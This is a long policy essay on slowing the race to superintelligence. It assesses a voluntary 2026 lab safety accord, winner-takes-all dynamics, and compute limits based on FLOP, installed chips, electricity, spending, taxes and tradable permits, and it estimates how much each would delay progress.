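The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which may raise antitrust concerns. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also reports that the accord is voluntary, and it contains no penalties. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", while Amodei called it "a start". The document says that turning the steps into law "may make sense" later.

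The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each lab would still gain just as much from speeding up, and Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before. Better audits might lead labs to do more safety research. In the model, if every lab raised the safety share of its compute from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall further if the labs didn't respond to the lower danger by racing harder. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4.1%. The accord doesn't require any particular safety share, so 53.6% is probably a generous estimate of what it could achieve. Making the four layers legally binding would not change this.

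### Whether the winner takes all

So far, leads in AI have not lasted. Anthropic's revenue was less than half of OpenAI's in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.7 times OpenAI's a year later. One disappointing model was then enough to stall OpenAI's growth. Axios reports that open models are closing the gap with the leading American companies, and rapidly falling costs help any follower catch up.

Investors also see more than one company as a possible winner. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's leaked prospectus laid out a path to more than $2 trillion. These valuations are still consistent with a single winner. If investors expected one company to end up worth $3 trillion and the other nothing, but couldn't tell which, they would value each at $1.5 trillion.

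Complete open publication would weaken the race even further. In Gan's model, labs that immediately publish every capability finding slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them can get ahead and each one's research adds to a danger they all face equally. Actual open releases fall well short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private. Anything they publish also reaches foreign rivals.

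Governments worry less about market share than about a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it is "not obvious" the winner would gain one. It adds that fear of a rival's dominance gives governments as much reason to cooperate as to race, and that cooperating would carry much less risk of catastrophe. In the 43 simulation games, teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, a pattern the organizers call "winners take all rather than winner takes all".

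But today's market may be a poor guide to a period when AI does most of the work of improving AI. Anthropic said in June that Claude already wrote more than 80% of the company's code. If each model helps build the next one faster, a small lead in time can grow into a large lead in ability.

Gan's takeoff period shows how this could happen. Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the period, and research with the same compute is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. A racing lab needs about 15 months to reach half of full capability and only three more to finish. According to the model's equations, a lab three months behind trails by about 6% of the scale in the sixth month and by half of the scale when the leader finishes. A lab one month behind still has a quarter of the scale left when the leader finishes.

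A three-month lead would be decisive only if the leader could use its better AI in that time to take the market, sabotage the follower's work or move even further ahead. Otherwise, the follower would finish three months later. The follower might also steal the leader's model, as players in the simulation games often did. In some games, the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, so a large lead could start a war instead of ending the race.

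Nobody can test the argument about self-improving AI before it is too late to change course, so a cautious competitor has to take it seriously even if it thinks the argument is probably wrong. The race also doesn't depend on the argument. In Gan's main case, the prize is already far from winner-takes-all, since a lab a year ahead of both its rivals has a 55% chance of winning it. If a head start mattered only half as much, that chance would fall to 44%. The three labs would then slow to 29 months, but the probability of catastrophe would still be 49%, about eight times as high as under the common rule.

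Close followers can make a race more dangerous. They reduce what a company can win by being slightly ahead, but they also leave the leader little time for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a small advantage takes few precautions. A company that is three months ahead can delay by at most three months before it loses first place, unless its closest rivals slow down too.

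## What a limit would count: operations, chips, power or money

Rivals that agree to slow down will want to check that the others are complying, so an agreement has to limit something they all measure in the same way. Most proposals would limit the operations that go into a model, the chips a country has installed, or the electricity its data centers use. An agreement could also, in principle, limit spending.

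The limit is meant to control capability, which operations, chips, power and money measure only indirectly. A model trained with twice as many operations isn't necessarily twice as dangerous. But it would be very hard to write a treaty limit on capability that two suspicious governments would interpret the same way, whereas inspectors from both can count chips.

### Converting power into chips and FLOP

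xAI's Colossus, which draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s (a similar chip with more memory), according to State of AI's *Compute Index*. A one-gigawatt site of the same kind would hold about 670,000 chips, or 700,000 if it were slightly more efficient. Suppose that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly the H100's peak rate for 16-bit numbers, and that training achieves 40% of this. The whole site then performs

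700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2.8×10²⁰ FLOP per second

In 100 days, that comes to 2.4×10²⁷ FLOP, almost five times the amount used to train Grok 4. The table gives the time and cost for some of the amounts in the proposals, assuming each chip costs $2 an hour.

| Training run (FLOP) | 16 H100s | One-gigawatt site | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 18 days | 36 seconds | $14,000 |
| 10²³ | 6 months | 6 minutes | $140,000 |
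| 10²⁴ | 5 years | 1 hour | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁷ | 5,000 years | 41 days | $1.4 billion |

At 25% utilization, every run would take 60% longer and cost 60% more. Newer chips would be faster. At OpenAI's Abilene site, a gigawatt supports about a million H100-equivalents, even after allowing for cooling. Differences of this size matter little here because the two main proposals for a training limit differ by a factor of a thousand.

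### Limits on training

The main provision of a 2023 draft treaty was a global compute cap. The treaty would have banned AI systems that needed more computation than a threshold chosen by the parties, and it called for negotiations on an agency to enforce the ban.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed agreement in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, potentially for decades. It would apply these rules:

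- Anyone may train a model with up to 10²² FLOP.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and officials monitor them.
- Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP are illegal.
- Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, is illegal above 10²³ FLOP.
- Clusters with more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in monitored facilities.

About 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Under the limit, a new model could use at most a tenth of the computation behind GPT-4, and a five-hundredth of that behind Grok 4. People could keep using today's models, but developers couldn't replace them with larger ones. The coalition could still authorize some specialized runs, such as those for medical purposes.

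The lower ceiling for post-training closes a loophole. Today's best models were trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more, so a developer who starts from one of them needs much less computation to reach a dangerous level than one who starts from scratch.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Most home computers have between a tenth and a third of one H100's capacity, so the limit would not affect households. An unmonitored cluster of the largest legal size could reach the reporting threshold in 18 days, the post-training ceiling in six months and 10²⁴ FLOP in five years. A hundred such clusters in separate buildings could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 18 days if they worked as efficiently as a single site. Splitting a run between distant sites usually slows it down, and the agreement would restrict research into distributed training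 to keep it that way.

Better algorithms are a more serious problem. If a new method needed only a tenth of the computation, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as good as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training methods and chips. Developers of monitored models could use only approved methods, such as those on an official list. The coalition could also lower the thresholds, and in an emergency the head of its technical body could do so alone for up to 30 days. Restricting research would be much more intrusive than counting FLOP, although Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research.

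A fixed threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper, so the agency enforcing it would have to supervise more companies. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok 3, came out in February 2025. If trends continue, Epoch AI expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030.

### Limits on running models

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes limits on both training and running models. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, he would cap the total computation behind any model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP, and an AI system's computing speed at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Companies would also have to report any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates.

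Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than MIRI's because MIRI wants to stop progress toward superintelligence well before anyone gets close, while Aguirre wants a hard barrier against superintelligence itself. He would leave less extreme systems mostly to liability law and licensing. He admits that compute is only "a proxy for capability, which is then a proxy for risk", and that the caps may have to fall as algorithms improve.

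The training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was generous when Aguirre published it in March 2025, a month after Grok 3's release. But Grok 4, released that July, used about half the compute it allows. If training compute kept growing at its usual rate of fivefold a year, a model would have passed the cap around the end of 2025, and the cap would now require some companies to train their next models with less compute than their current ones.

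Any limit on training needs rules for which computation counts toward a model's total. Keep the Future Human, in its appendices, includes the original model's training in the total for a fine-tuned model. It also includes the larger model's training in the total for a distilled model, which learns from the larger model's output. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9×10²⁶ FLOP and uses its output to train a small one with another 2×10²⁶. The small model counts as 1.1×10²⁷ FLOP and exceeds the cap. Without this rule, the company could get past the limit by building on its earlier models in steps that each stayed under it.

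The appendices exclude trial models that are trained and then discarded. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure how much computation went into a model, but it leaves out a lot of research. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, so a company could stay below the cap and still spend billions of dollars on experiments that improve its next model.

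The cap on running speed is needed because a company can make a finished model more powerful by running many copies at once. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) estimates that a model with 500 billion parameters uses about 8×10¹⁴ FLOP to handle a query of 750 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), or about 10¹² FLOP per token. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, the model could process almost 100 million tokens a second, enough for nearly a million copies that each write 100 tokens a second. Running them would take at least 250,000 H100s.

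This seems a very loose limit if the copies work on AI research. A million tireless researchers might discover better algorithms quickly, even if they could never train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP. Aguirre calls the figure a starting point that governments could adjust. Governments would also have to decide when many copies count as one system. Otherwise, a company could divide its million copies into ten groups and run each group at full speed.

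### Installed chips and Plan A

A limit on installed chips covers experiments, training and running models, so officials don't have to decide where one model ends and another begins. The best-known example is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as part of a scenario that runs to 2040. It is a recommendation rather than a forecast.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who wrote part of the plan, explains how the plan would begin. The United States and China would tell chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. They would trace existing chips through sales records and other evidence, and the AI Futures Project expects them to find 98.5% of those chips. They would then move the chips to licensed data centers that both countries can audit. Once each government knew how much computing power the other had, the two could agree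 on how fast it may grow.

They would enforce the limit through what Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* describes as an international cap-and-trade system for compute. In such a system, governments issue a fixed total of permits, which holders may buy and sell. If the permits cover 100 million H100-equivalents and a developer wants another million, it has to buy permits from someone who is willing to run a million fewer. The total stays the same, and the chips go to whoever values them most. (How Plan A would divide the total between countries is a separate matter.)

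Accounts differ considerably on how fast Plan A lets compute grow. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary from August, describe a cap of one doubling a year. The scenario itself limits growth in the production of compute to fourfold a year. Its technical supplement, as quoted in Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, has the total stock growing about fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude) from 2030 to 2033, and between about 1.3-fold and twofold a year (0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude) from 2034 to 2040. One doubling a year matches only the top of the later range. Doubling every year from 2030 to 2040 would multiply the stock by about 1,000, while the supplement's rates multiply it by about 10,000.

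The world's stock of compute grew 2.6-fold in the past year, so Plan A would allow faster growth in the early 2030s than companies manage today. The cap would still restrict them, because in the scenario AI and robots can by then build factories far faster than people can. The US cap in 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents, about 250 times as many as chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. At Abilene's efficiency, those chips would need more than 4,000 gigawatts. If energy efficiency kept improving by about a third a year, they would still need around 700 gigawatts, well above average US electricity use today.

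Plan A slows the race to superintelligence mainly by capping how capable AI may become and limiting progress in software, not by capping hardware. The two countries raise the capability cap together. In the mid-2030s, they stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts and use it to work on safety.

Forethought, a research group, objects that this creates a dangerous overhang, meaning chips or methods that accumulate while a limit holds and could suddenly speed up progress if someone broke it. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. After the hundredfold growth of 2030 to 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it would take less than a day. The objection is weaker if the danger depends mainly on how much researchers know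 about safety when the explosion begins, because Plan A gives them years to learn. But either side could gain so much from breaking the agreement that both would have to worry constantly that the other would do so.

Forethought would rather start by freezing hardware, banning new compute and new chip factories, while letting software improve slowly. This is a cap on installed chips with zero growth. One disadvantage is that a secret project can steal better software much more easily than a million chips. Larger models that reason in readable text may also be safer than smaller ones that reason in a form people can't follow. Forethought's best argument is that a freeze is easier to reverse. Countries could build more data centers if the freeze proved to be a mistake, whereas undoing Plan A's growth would mean destroying some of the most valuable property in the world.

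*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, also objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding its limits. This matters more for a cap that grows every year than for a freeze, because the parties can dispute each increase.

### What counts as a chip, and whose it is

A limit on the number of chips would be nearly useless. Nvidia's 2026 chips average almost four H100-equivalents each, so a company that replaced a million H100s with a million new chips would almost quadruple its computing power. Proposals therefore count H100-equivalents, but this unit ignores memory. If H100-equivalents were frozen, companies would buy chips with more memory and faster connections, and their capacity to run agents would keep growing. Negotiators could close much of this loophole by including memory in the unit.

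Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, a limit on each company would also need a rule for assigning chips to companies. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns compute to the developer that procures and controls it, but this leaves difficult cases. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, either company could reasonably claim that the chips belong in the other's total. Epoch AI thinks its choices in such cases may change its estimates for developers by 10–25%. A national total avoids the problem if both companies are in the same country.

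### Electricity

Power is the simplest thing to limit. In *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, on the blog Continuations, the venture capitalist Albert Wenger proposes that the United States and China agree on how many gigawatts of additional data centers they may build. Other countries could join, and might be allowed to build more to serve their own people. Wenger argues that AI needs huge amounts of new capacity to improve itself, so even a coarse limit would cause a significant delay. Data centers of a gigawatt or more are also hard to hide because they are visible from space.

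Wenger doesn't suggest a number. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 and forecasts 370 by 2031. The table compares two possible limits with this baseline. It assumes that computing per megawatt grows 40% a year, as it has recently at the largest sites, and that owners replace all their old chips.

| Limit from 2026 | Power in 2031 (gigawatts) | Growth in computing power |
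|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 66-fold |
| 10 new gigawatts a year | 80 | 14-fold |
| No new gigawatts | 30 | 5-fold |

Even a complete freeze on electrical power would let computing power grow fivefold in five years if owners replaced every chip. They might not, since that would be very expensive, but a shortage of permitted electricity would give them a strong reason to. A power limit would therefore have to fall every year just to hold computing power constant, and someone would have to estimate in advance how much more efficient chips would become.

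The number of chips per gigawatt also changes quickly. A planned Japanese data center will run 27,500 of Nvidia's new Rubin chips on 140 megawatts, according to The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots*. That is fewer than 200,000 chips per gigawatt, compared with about 670,000 at Colossus, although each Rubin chip is far more powerful. An observer who knows only a site's power use can therefore misjudge its computing power by a large factor. Two countries with equal power limits could also end up with very different amounts of computing. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia uses 2.6 times as much power per unit of computing as Abilene does.

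A power limit also has to specify which data centers count. Wenger suggests that countries declare those of a gigawatt or more, but only two or three sites are that large today. A company could build three sites of 900 megawatts and declare none of them. A lower threshold would bring in data centers that mostly store photos or process payments, and inspectors would have to look at the chips after all. A power limit probably works best as an early measure while governments prepare to count chips.

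### Money

No one seems to have published a detailed cap on AI investment, even though companies, investors and journalists discuss spending more than any other figure. Money has some advantages as a unit. Publicly traded companies report their capital spending every quarter, and auditors check their annual accounts. A cap on total spending could also cover researchers' salaries and training data, which hardware limits would not cover.

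It is hard to decide which spending a limit should count. Outside investors are paying for four-fifths of Meta's data centers in Louisiana and Texas, so a limit on Meta's own capital spending would miss most of the data centers' cost. If a limit covered both Amazon's chip purchases and the rent Anthropic pays to use the chips, it would count the same computing power twice. Amazon also builds warehouses, and Meta uses many of its chips to recommend videos, so each company would have to separate its AI spending from the rest and would have an incentive to understate the AI share.

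Equal spending doesn't buy equal computing power. Google designs its own chips, so it avoids paying Nvidia's full profit margin. A government can subsidize a company's land, loans or electricity without the subsidy appearing in the company's accounts. American and Chinese companies also pay different prices in different currencies, so a limit set in dollars would change in yuan whenever the exchange rate did.

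A spending cap might lower the price of the computing power it is meant to limit. If a cap halved spending on AI chips, and chipmakers responded to the weaker demand by cutting prices by a third, companies would still buy three-quarters as many chips as before. Chips would also keep improving, so the same money would buy more computing power every year.

These problems are smaller if governments use money only to check other figures. A company that declares 100,000 chips but has paid for 200,000 would have to explain where the rest are.

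### Taxes on compute

A government could instead make compute more expensive and let companies decide how much to buy. Bornstein and Bedi list taxes on electricity, FLOP and the tokens that companies sell, among other options. A tax is easier to adopt than a cap because each country can start alone. But it fixes the price and leaves the quantity uncertain, and a company that expects to win an enormous prize may pay the tax.

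One proposal would charge data centers 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour to reduce emissions. A one-gigawatt site that ran all year would owe about $456 million. Its 700,000 H100s would earn about $12 billion in rent that year, so the tax would take less than 4% of that. The tax would probably have to be many times higher to slow the race noticeably.

Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* argues that a compute tax could slow innovation and make the United States less competitive. A tax meant to restrain the race is supposed to slow innovation, so the first objection will persuade only people who don't want restraint. The competitiveness objection is more serious if only the United States has the tax, but it would mostly disappear if China adopted an equivalent one.

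More expensive compute doesn't always make AI safer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who divide their compute between performance and safety:

performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α ÷ performance^θ

Here α and β measure how much extra compute helps, θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and A and B are constants. "Safety" means the odds that a developer avoids a disaster, so a value of 1 means a 50% chance. When identical developers compete, a higher price for compute makes them safer only if θ is greater than α/β.

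Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a higher price leads a developer to halve both kinds of compute. If θ is 2, its safety rises from 1 to 1.41, and its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 50% to 59%. If θ is 0.5, its safety falls to 0.84 and its chance to 46%. The developer builds a less powerful system in both cases, but in the second case the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of lower power. Nobody knows the value of θ for future systems. A cap on all of a company's chips would carry the same risk as a tax, whereas a limit on large training runs would leave the company free to buy more compute for safety research.

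Jensen and colleagues also find that a very large subsidy to a single developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it has no need to hurry. A balanced cap rules out such a subsidy, since the rivals would never agree to one.

### Permits that reward efficiency

Bornstein and Bedi propose a cap-and-trade system for AI, but its purpose is quite different from Plan A's. They want companies to use less computation to run their models, so that emissions fall and universities and smaller companies can compete. Efficient companies could sell the permits they don't need.

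Bornstein and Bedi describe two common ways to give out free permits. Under grandfathering, a company receives permits for a fraction of the compute it used in the past. If it used 10²⁷ FLOP last year and the fraction is 90%, it may use 9×10²⁶ this year. Under benchmarking, a company receives permits in proportion to its output, based on a standard amount of compute per unit. If the standard is 7×10¹⁴ FLOP per query, a company that answers a billion queries gets permits for 7×10²³ FLOP, and one that answers ten billion gets ten times as many.

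Grandfathering can limit the total. Benchmarking, which most existing emissions systems use, doesn't limit it unless officials also set a ceiling, because every new customer brings new permits. Benchmarking without a ceiling is acceptable for reducing waste, but an agreement to slow the race could not rely on it.

The paper's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that found ways to match leading models at a fraction of the cost after the United States restricted chip exports to China. Bornstein and Bedi welcome this as proof that scarcity encourages efficiency. But it also means that any limit on hardware would push developers toward research that makes the limit less effective, which is a problem for anyone trying to delay superintelligence.

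### Combining the units

If the rivals froze installed capacity in H100-equivalents for two years, their total computing power would stay the same, at least by that measure. If they froze electricity use instead, it could double, and if they froze annual spending at its 2025 level, it would roughly triple. Installed capacity therefore seems the best basis for a limit that must remain balanced for several years.

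A freeze on chips would not be enough by itself, because developers could still train much larger models by taking chips from other uses. The leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. The chips that companies had bought by then could together perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a day and a half, and even 1% of them could do it in five months. A ceiling on training runs would prevent these larger models, but without a limit on chips, companies could run ever more copies of the models they already had.

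MIRI's proposal combines a training limit with control over clusters of chips, and Aguirre's would limit both training and running speed. Plan A combines a limit on chips with a ceiling on capability. Developers can use better algorithms to get around any limit on hardware, so MIRI and the AI Futures Project also want to restrain software.

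## How far a compute limit would slow progress

Cutting compute in half would slow AI progress by less than half. Researchers would drop their least promising experiments first, better algorithms would get more out of the remaining chips, and AI models would do a growing share of the research. The delay from any limit depends on the size of these effects, and the available estimates are rough.

### Compute and the speed of research

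Gan's model of the takeoff period relates the two with a simple law:

speed of progress = research productivity × (research share × compute)^ε

Research productivity rises as AI models become more useful to researchers. The research share is the fraction of a lab's compute that goes to capability research. The exponent ε determines how much progress speeds up when compute increases. Gan assumes ε is one half, so quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of progress.

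Suppose racing labs would finish the takeoff period in 18 months, and a rule makes them cut their research share from 50% to 25%. They start out 29% slower, but the period lengthens only to 22.1 months. Installed compute doubles every six months in the model, so a slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage. The new length in months, T, comes from

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(old share ÷ new share) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

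With half the share, the right side is 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59, which makes T 22.1 months.

A freeze on compute has a larger effect because it stops this growth. According to the paper's formula, the labs need as much research as their starting compute could do in 31.7 months, so a freeze at the start would stretch the period to that length. Freezing compute and halving the research share would stretch it to 44.8 months. Gan doesn't report these two figures; they are calculated from the formula. The table's figures for other values of ε are calculated the same way, on the assumption that the race would still take 18 months without a limit.

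| Length of the takeoff period (months) | ε = 1/4 | ε = 1/2 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the research share | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 |
| Freeze compute at the start | 23.6 | 31.7 | 60.6 |
| Both | 28.1 | 44.8 | 121.2 |

The exponent ε makes little difference if labs only halve their research share, but it makes a large difference under a freeze. A freeze adds less than six months at ε = 1/4 and more than triples the length of the period at ε = 1. Gan assumed ε = 1/2, so the 31.7-month figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

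The timing of the freeze matters about as much. If it began a year before the takeoff period, the labs would enter the period with a quarter of the compute and need 63 months to finish. If it began a year into the period, they would finish in 19.2 months, only five weeks late, because by the start of the freeze they would have done more than half of the research and doubled their original research capacity. These figures are also calculated from Gan's formula.

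The freeze also has to apply to the labs themselves. Because the leading developers hold only part of the world's chips, they could still double their compute under a freeze on the world total by outbidding other users. Doing so at the start would shorten the period from 31.7 months to 22.4 and remove most of the freeze's benefit.

### When progress depends on growth in compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expect a limit to have a much stronger effect. They measure progress by time horizon, the time a skilled person would need for software tasks that an AI agent completes in half of its attempts. The research group METR found that time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

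In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a developer's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms, and algorithms improve only through experiments that use compute. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates over the period they studied, they derive that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute. If compute grew half as fast, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

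If compute doubled every 12 months instead of every six, the takeoff period would lengthen from 18 months to 22.5 under Gan's formula, while 18 months of progress would take 36 in the model by Whitfill and colleagues. The results differ because Gan's model includes AI speeding up research as it improves, which Whitfill and colleagues deliberately leave out. Their model is therefore a better fit for the years before AI does most of the research, and Gan's for the period after that. This is another reason to expect an early limit to slow progress more than a late one.

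As a test, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family uses nearly the same algorithms, so differences between its models come mostly from compute. Time horizons rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, over about four orders of magnitude, though the gains leveled off somewhat at the highest levels of compute. Two families are too few for the result to be conclusive.

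They also applied the model to OpenAI's 2025 forecasts of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Agents that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. Agents that complete them 80% of the time would arrive seven years later than if the trend continued. OpenAI's plans have changed since, but if the model is right, even a moderate slowdown in compute growth could delay the most demanding abilities by years.

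### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the training compute needed for a given ability falls. A threefold annual improvement means developers can match this year's model next year with a third of the compute.

Estimates of the yearly improvement differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at roughly two to six times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates of 3, 3.5 and 10 times. The estimate of 10 comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every two months.

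Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and a benchmark stops being informative once most models do well on it. Researchers commonly draw a line through the models that reached a given score with the least compute, often using only a handful of points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, compute efficiency would improve 5¹² times, or about 240 million times, in a year, which Epoch AI rightly dismisses. Comparing models released further apart gives a more believable figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3, and its higher scores suggest that efficiency improved two to five times a year.

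The highest estimates describe how quickly followers catch up with existing abilities. Reaching new abilities with less compute is harder. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute needed for modest abilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it covers, but progress at the frontier came mainly from using more compute. A compute limit would therefore probably delay new abilities much more than the spread of existing ones.

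### Whether better algorithms need more compute

If developers need ever more compute to improve their algorithms, a limit on hardware also slows software progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of an estimated 22,000-fold improvement in algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from a small language model and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. The innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold improvement, and others in the literature accounted for less than another tenfold.

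Most of the missing improvement seems to come from methods that help more as models grow. The main one is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3×10¹⁶. A smaller gain came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. In total, they could account for a 3,360-fold improvement, which is the product of a factor of 352 from the transformer, 3.7 from the new rule, and about 2.6 from everything else.

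A developer whose training runs stopped growing would miss most gains of this kind. But Gundlach and colleagues used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP in their experiments, extrapolated the results to runs 100,000 times as large, and left out improvements in post-training.

Epoch AI thinks much of the progress came from better training data. Developers now filter their data carefully and use larger models to write some of it. DistilBERT, an early model that learned from the output of a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with about 3% of its training compute. A compute limit would do less to prevent gains like this, although someone must first train the larger model.

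Developers also need compute to find out which ideas work, and these experiments use much of the research compute that doesn't go into final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations look good in small tests but fail in large ones. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to measure whether extra researchers can make up for missing compute. They largely can in its main model, but hardly at all once the estimate accounts for the growing amount of compute that frontier experiments need. A shortage of compute for experiments would limit AI researchers as well as human ones.

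According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress could keep accelerating without more compute or human staff only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement by more than 1%. Better algorithms produce more capable AI models, which help find the next improvement, but the remaining ideas may be harder to find. From current data, they calculate that sustaining the acceleration would require each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark scores, to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised productivity by about 9%.

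If that is right, progress would slow down under a compute freeze today, provided the number of researchers also stopped growing. Above 15%, progress would accelerate despite the freeze. The 9% is a rough estimate from how much engineers say AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising, so a compute limit may become much less effective within a few years.

### How a fixed threshold loses force

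In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training: more people can afford a given ability, and everyone gets more ability for the same money. Training a system to recognize images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed limit on the number of operations in a training run stops neither effect, because developers can still achieve more with the same number of operations.

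Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach an ability governments consider dangerous when MIRI's agreement takes effect. The table shows how soon developers could reach the same ability within the agreement's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, or within the 10²² FLOP that anyone may use, if algorithms kept improving at a steady rate.

| Improvement per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²² FLOP is enough |
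|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 11.4 | 22.7 |
| 3 times | 4.2 | 8.4 |
| 10 times | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 2.2 |

The limit would slow these improvements by banning large experiments, so the lower rates are more plausible under an agreement. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this, because they imply improvement of only about 1.5 times a year at small scales. But even at three times a year, a ceiling that seems strict at first would allow the dangerous model after about four years.

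Governments could lower the ceiling every year to keep up, but Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that they would then have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train a dangerous model, compute limits would no longer be practical. Barnett, who works at MIRI, therefore thinks governments would probably need research restrictions like those in MIRI's agreement to hold back AI for more than a few months.

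Such restrictions would have to come early. Governments can move or switch off chips, but they can't make researchers forget a published method, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Rules for human researchers would also achieve much less once AI could do the research. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it, so once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to control far smaller sites than any training limit covers.

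### What accumulates behind a limit

Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's critique of Plan A, estimates how much the overhang would speed up an intelligence explosion. If compute had grown 100-fold by 2033 and each tenfold increase made progress five times as fast, a collapse of the agreement that year would lead to an intelligence explosion 25 times (5 × 5) as fast as one without the extra chips.

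The factor of 25 depends on an uncertain exponent, ε. A fivefold gain from ten times the compute corresponds to an ε of about 0.7. With Gan's value of 0.5, 100 times the compute would make progress 10 times as fast rather than 25, which is still a huge acceleration.

Some work also takes time no matter how many chips are available. A reader of Forethought's post points out that if an experiment takes a week to give results, extra compute doesn't shorten the week. Suppose such waiting takes up a tenth of the time needed for a year's progress. Making everything else 25 times as fast would cut the year to about 50 days, rather than the 15 it would take if the waiting sped up too. Even with unlimited compute, the same progress would take 36 days.

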